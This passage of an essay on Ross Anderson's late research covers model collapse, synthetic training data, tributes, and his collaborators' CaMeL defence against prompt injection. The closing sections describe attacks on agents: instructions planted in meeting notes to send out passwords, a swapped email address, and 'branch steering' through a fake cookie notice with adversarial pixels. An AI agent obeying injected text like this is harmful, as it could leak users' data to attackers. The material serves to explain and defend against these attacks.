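$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

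If each round's data replace the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error. When the data accumulate instead, those from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total when they arrive, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as the first round's did. The sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the squared error is at most about 64% higher than the first model's, however many rounds there are.

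Accumulation worked less well for images. A model trained on photographs of faces still got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses, while continuing to show broad differences such as gender. This was a slower form of the loss of rare cases that Shumailov and colleagues had described.

Two of the same researchers later widened the argument. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They criticised the preprint for defining collapse as the loss of rare cases or the blurring together of distinct ones, but presenting other effects as evidence. In the Gaussian result, the distance grows because the mean drifts. In the language model experiment, perplexity levelled off after a few generations, and the later models began to produce odd text that the first would never have produced,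 which is a different fault from losing rare cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked how long collapse would take. When a model copies the frequencies in its sample, as in the 1% example, the expected number of rounds before only one category remains is proportional to the size of the sample and the variety of the original data. They calculated that, at the scale of all public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. They concluded that catastrophic failure is unlikely, but that the loss of rare cases is a real concern and nobody knows how fast it would happen.

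The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The Nature paper included a test with some original data and called access to such data crucial. On the day it appeared, Shumailov told Gizmodo that models break down "due to indiscriminate training on synthetic data", but much of the press coverage left out the word "indiscriminate".

### Replies to the objection

Total collapse may be very slow, but rare cases can disappear quickly. Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A larger collection protects common words, but a word that occurs only once is at risk however large the collection is. If new data replace old, a word that occurs once in a trillion words has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, the same as a category that makes up 1% of a sample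 of 100.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to measuring average error over many imagined sequences of models. In practice there is only one sequence, and it can be certain to lose its diversity regardless of the average error.

The strongest theoretical reply came from a group at Meta and New York University. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. In the simplest case, with $N$ examples of which a fraction $p$ are synthetic, the error is approximately

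$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p^2 c^2$$

where $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More examples shrink the first term but not the second. Unless developers remove nearly all the synthetic data, adding more of the same mixture eventually stops helping, and Dohmatob and colleagues say that as little as 1% can cause this. The formula also shows how small the effect can be. At 1%, the second term is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone, so only a model with very little other error would notice it.

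This result does not contradict the one on accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows forever, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as data increase. They also made different assumptions about the quality of synthetic data. In the accumulation theory, larger samples make each model and its synthetic data more accurate. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data stay wrong by a fixed amount however much there is. The main question is therefore how good the synthetic data are. In a test on short stories with GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues expected improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this.

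### How developers use synthetic data

Developers now deliberately generate synthetic data on a large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code. Most of it came from rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a good human document, for example as questions and answers.

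The best evidence on whether this does harm comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta that trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights. Given enough data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text. Textbook-style material, which a model writes from an outline or keywords, did worse than rephrased text. A mixture that was two-thirds textbook-style did worse than web text alone, a result that Kang and colleagues say fits the predictions of model collapse. This suggests that the human document behind each rephrased text matters. But the study covered only one round of training, so it cannot show what happens when each generation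 of models rephrases the output of the last.

Smaller experiments had been less encouraging. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) found that a small GPT-2 model got worse at predicting human text as the synthetic share of its training data rose, even in a single round of training.

At the other extreme, *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes models trained entirely on synthetic text, which other models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million weights scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational PDFs, even after those models had received extra training in answering questions. It did badly on tests of broad web knowledge compared with other open models. When one large model wrote all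 the questions, the wording was too uniform, so the team trained a separate model and varied the type, difficulty and style of question at random.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such results. It treats models as a network in which some learn from others, and shows that a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing if its sources are anchored to stable data. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported on research suggesting that even tiny amounts of real human data may prevent collapse.

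These findings are reassuring about synthetic data that developers choose and check, but less so about the unlabelled AI text that Anderson had compared to pollution. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), the Pew Research Center reported in August 2026 finding signs of AI writing on over a third of the pages put online since ChatGPT came out. Filtering can remove some of this text, but a filter that favours typical, well-written pages may also remove the rare material that is at risk of being lost first in model collapse. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the harm falls hardest on marginalised communities and those with few resources. The Nature paper had made a similar point about fairness.

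A related problem can arise without any training. Many AI systems search for documents before they answer, and AI now writes some of those documents. In *RAG Collapse*, Smith (2026) simulated systems that retrieved references they had written themselves, and 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. A single self-written reference could cause collapse, because the models cited their own writing disproportionately, even when Smith controlled for its quality.

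## Tributes and the collaborators' own work since March 2024

Anderson died at his home in Cambridge on 28 March 2024, aged 67. Many of the people who wrote about him in the following days had known him through banking security, encryption policy or the workshops he founded, and they wrote little about machine learning.

### Machine learning in the tributes

The day after Anderson's death, the news site The Record published a short notice by Martin, *Ross Anderson, professor and famed author of ‘Security Engineering,’ passes away*. It listed machine learning first among Anderson's research topics, ahead of cryptographic protocols and breaking ciphers, but gave no details.

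Computer Weekly's *Obituary* covers cash machines, ciphers, health service computing and Anderson's campaign against compulsory retirement, but leaves out his machine learning research. It mentions AI only in a line from his reply to two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, about access to encrypted messages. He wrote that using AI to replace police officers, social workers and teachers was "magical thinking that leads to bad policy".

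In his tribute, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had known Anderson for more than thirty years, wrote that Anderson had published on block ciphers in the 1990s and on the security of large language models in 2023. Schneier mentioned both to show his friend's range, and did not describe the later work.

Stajano revised his memoir of Anderson for the Royal Society in January 2026, eighteen months after the Nature paper came out. He gave Anderson's AI research three sentences and called the paper "the final feather in his research cap". It is the only work on machine learning among the 17 by Anderson that he cited. Stajano warned readers that he was leaving out most of the themes of Anderson's last two decades, so the brief treatment is not a judgment on the work. Still, his closing list of Anderson's main contributions included security economics, banking security, the Serpent cipher and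 the cybercrime centre, but not machine learning. He also described model collapse as an insight of Anderson and Shumailov together, although Anderson had not proposed the idea.

In early 2026 saar, a Substack writer who had worked with Anderson on bank cards, published a tribute. He wrote that he would particularly have loved to hear Anderson's views on the current state of AI.

### The bibliography

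The subject is much more prominent in the list of Anderson's publications. Richard Clayton, a former student who later ran the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, compiled it for the memorial volume, Stajano's *Rossfest Festschrift* (2025). Anderson's own last list had 302 entries. Clayton found just under 400 documents, partly because he counted different versions of the same paper separately and partly because Anderson had overlooked some.

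Clayton lists 23 documents from 2019 to 2024 under "Machine learning and signal processing". That is about 6% of the total, but Anderson did not write about machine learning for most of his career. Clayton's numbering by year puts between 50 and 60 documents in those six years, so the 23 make up about two-fifths of what Anderson published from 2019 on.

The heading is broad, so the true share is somewhat lower. Three of the 23 are about sound and smartphones, including one on inferring what someone typed from the sound of their taps. Trojan Source and the study of its disclosure are about program code. But the list also includes several machine learning papers that never became well known, on attacks against agents trained by trial and error, networks that read three-dimensional scans, and software that fills in missing parts of pictures. A 2023 paper is about adversarial examples that people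 can make by hand.

### The symposium and the Festschrift

Stajano, Shumailov and four other former students organised a symposium in Cambridge on 25 March 2025 and chose the papers for the Festschrift. More than 170 people registered, and Dietrich (2025), in *Review of RossFest, Cambridge, UK; March 25, 2025*, reported over 100 in the auditorium. The University of Cambridge thanked Google DeepMind, where Shumailov then worked, as one of three sponsors that made the day free to attend.

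None of the 18 papers in the Festschrift appears from its title to be about machine learning security. The organisers had asked for short papers on any security topic, and received work on subjects including steganography, medical records, ransomware, liability and threat modelling. The paper closest to Anderson's late work is one by Alice Hutchings and Alastair Beresford on coordinated disclosure, which was also the subject of *Talking Trojan*.

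The volume also contains 30 one-page memories. Boucher wrote about his supervisor's honesty and care for students, and did not mention their attacks on text and code. Jenny Blessing, who worked with them on *When Vision Fails*, remembered Anderson leaning back in a meeting about encrypted messaging and beginning a story about the privatisation of the electricity industry. Shumailov, Papernot and Zhao did not contribute memories, though they had dedicated the Nature paper to Anderson.

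Markus Kuhn, an early student of Anderson's who became a lecturer in the department, wrote that Anderson taught software engineering for decades without ever being fluent in a programming language. It therefore seems unlikely that Anderson ran the experiments for the machine learning papers himself.

Only Kevin Fu mentioned machine learning. One of the last dealings that Fu, a former acting director of medical device security at the US Food and Drug Administration, had with Anderson was over a webinar he called memorable, Anderson's 2022 lecture "Security Engineering of Machine Learning". The two had met in 1997, when Anderson was speaking about the security of clinical records, so Fu was also an old friend from another field.

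### Where the collaborators went

Shumailov left his post as a senior research scientist at DeepMind to start a business. By October 2025 he had written on his website that he was building a company "to secure AI of the future". The business, AI Sequrity Company, sold protection against prompt injection. Zhao joined him, as did Edoardo Debenedetti, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. The venture seems to have been short-lived. A June 2026 copy of its homepage opens with a notice that the company "is winding down".

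The same page lists Zhao as an assistant professor at Imperial College London, where he leads a laboratory working on AI, hardware and security. He also helps Mullins, one of Anderson's co-authors, supervise Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student working on machine learning security in Anderson's old department at Cambridge. Papernot is still at the University of Toronto and belongs to the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Boucher has worked at Microsoft.

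Four of Anderson's five co-authors on sponge examples (Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins and Papernot) still write together, and in January 2026 they published a paper with Foerster on protecting AI agents.

### Defending the system around the model

Shumailov and Papernot began to treat language models as a security engineering problem while Anderson was alive. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), they and several colleagues argued that controlling what a model may output is a computer security problem, and cited Anderson's textbook. A filter that judges each answer separately can fail, because an attacker can request harmless pieces one at a time and then combine them.

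Prompt injection presents a similar difficulty. In prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. It matters most for agents, which can send email, move files or spend money. A typical agent repeatedly reads something, decides what to do and acts. Anything it reads can influence its next decision, so any web page or message could be used to give it instructions.

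CaMeL is a defence that keeps the user's orders apart from everything else. Debenedetti, Shumailov and eight colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their co-authors included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken so many defences against adversarial examples in 2020. As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the design divides the work among two language models and an ordinary program:

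- The planner is a model that sees the user's request but no outside material. It writes the whole plan in advance, as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- The quarantined model reads the outside material and returns the pieces of information that the plan asks for. It cannot change the plan.
- The interpreter is conventional software that runs the plan and enforces rules about what each step may do with which data.

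Suppose a user asks an agent to email a budget to the person named in some meeting notes. The planner writes four steps: open the notes, use the quarantined model to extract the person's address, fetch the budget, and send it to that address. An attacker who can edit the notes adds an order to send the company's passwords to a stranger. The order may well mislead the quarantined model, but no passwords are sent, because the planner never receives the notes and no step in its plan fetches passwords.

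A cleverer attacker leaves the plan alone and changes the address in the notes, so every step runs as written but the budget goes to the wrong person. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so CaMeL also attaches permissions to data. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin and checks before each tool call whether data from that origin may be used in that way. If a rule allowed the budget to go only to addresses inside the company, the interpreter would refuse to send it to the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a general permission to send email would be too loose because an injected prompt could use it to send out secrets in a plausible message.

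### Where the ideas came from

CaMeL is the kind of system-level control that Shumailov had called for in his thesis. The design resembles Anderson's way of thinking, but it has more direct sources. Foerster and colleagues trace the use of two models to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. CaMeL also draws on two older ideas in software security, control-flow integrity (the guarantee that a program takes only the steps its author laid down) and capabilities (permissions that travel with the thing they protect). In 2012 Anderson co-wrote a paper on CHERI, a Cambridge processor design that builds capabilities into the hardware.

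Others have since taken up this approach. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), which cites CaMeL, gives the best reason for it in its title. If a model can always be fooled, the protection has to come from outside the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to systems in which several agents work together. It cites *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a May 2026 paper by Christodorescu and colleagues.

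### What the protection costs

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email, the necessary steps are in text that the planner isn't allowed to see. In Fides, a similar system, the planner chooses one step at a time without seeing the results of earlier steps, but the same problem remains.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes the choice of language, arguing that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information might flow. It recommends a small, purpose-built language with limits on loops and only simple conditions.

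CaMeL was designed for agents that use well-defined tools, such as a function that takes an address, a subject and a message. Foerster and colleagues tried it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This is much harder, since a click at a given point might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there. The planner cannot see the screen, so it must plan in advance for every situation it can foresee. For instance, the plan may have the quarantined model describe the screen, check whether a cookie notice is visible, and close it if so.

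The plans become very long. On AgentDojo, a test with simulated email and calendars, a CaMeL plan averaged 52 lines, with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. On the computer tasks, the improved version averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of each plan consisted of alternatives the agent never needed.

The group measured performance on OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. With the strongest commercial models, the protected agent kept at most 57% of an unprotected agent's performance. Some smaller open models did better with the protection, by up to 19%, perhaps because a detailed plan helps a weak model more than it restricts it. A company would have to be very worried about prompt injection to accept such a large loss in a strong agent's performance, though Foerster and colleagues found that better planners and repeated attempts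 narrowed the gap.

This version doesn't stop every attack either. It leaves out CaMeL's rules about data because they need tools with a clear meaning, which a click lacks. An attacker can then trick the agent into taking a harmful path that is already in its plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included dealing with cookie notices, so it clicked and went to the attacker's website.

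They considered two ways to catch this. One compares the quarantined model's output with the web page's underlying code, but an attacker who writes the advertisement also writes that part of the code. The other uses a separate model to check the answer. They attacked this second check by altering the pixels of an advertisement so that the quarantined model gave a plausible explanation and plausible coordinates for the wrong place. The altered advertisement is an adversarial example, and the check depends on such images seldom fooling two different models at once. Anderson's group had studied this kind of transfer between models in 2018. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against branch steering on computer screens to work only some of the time.
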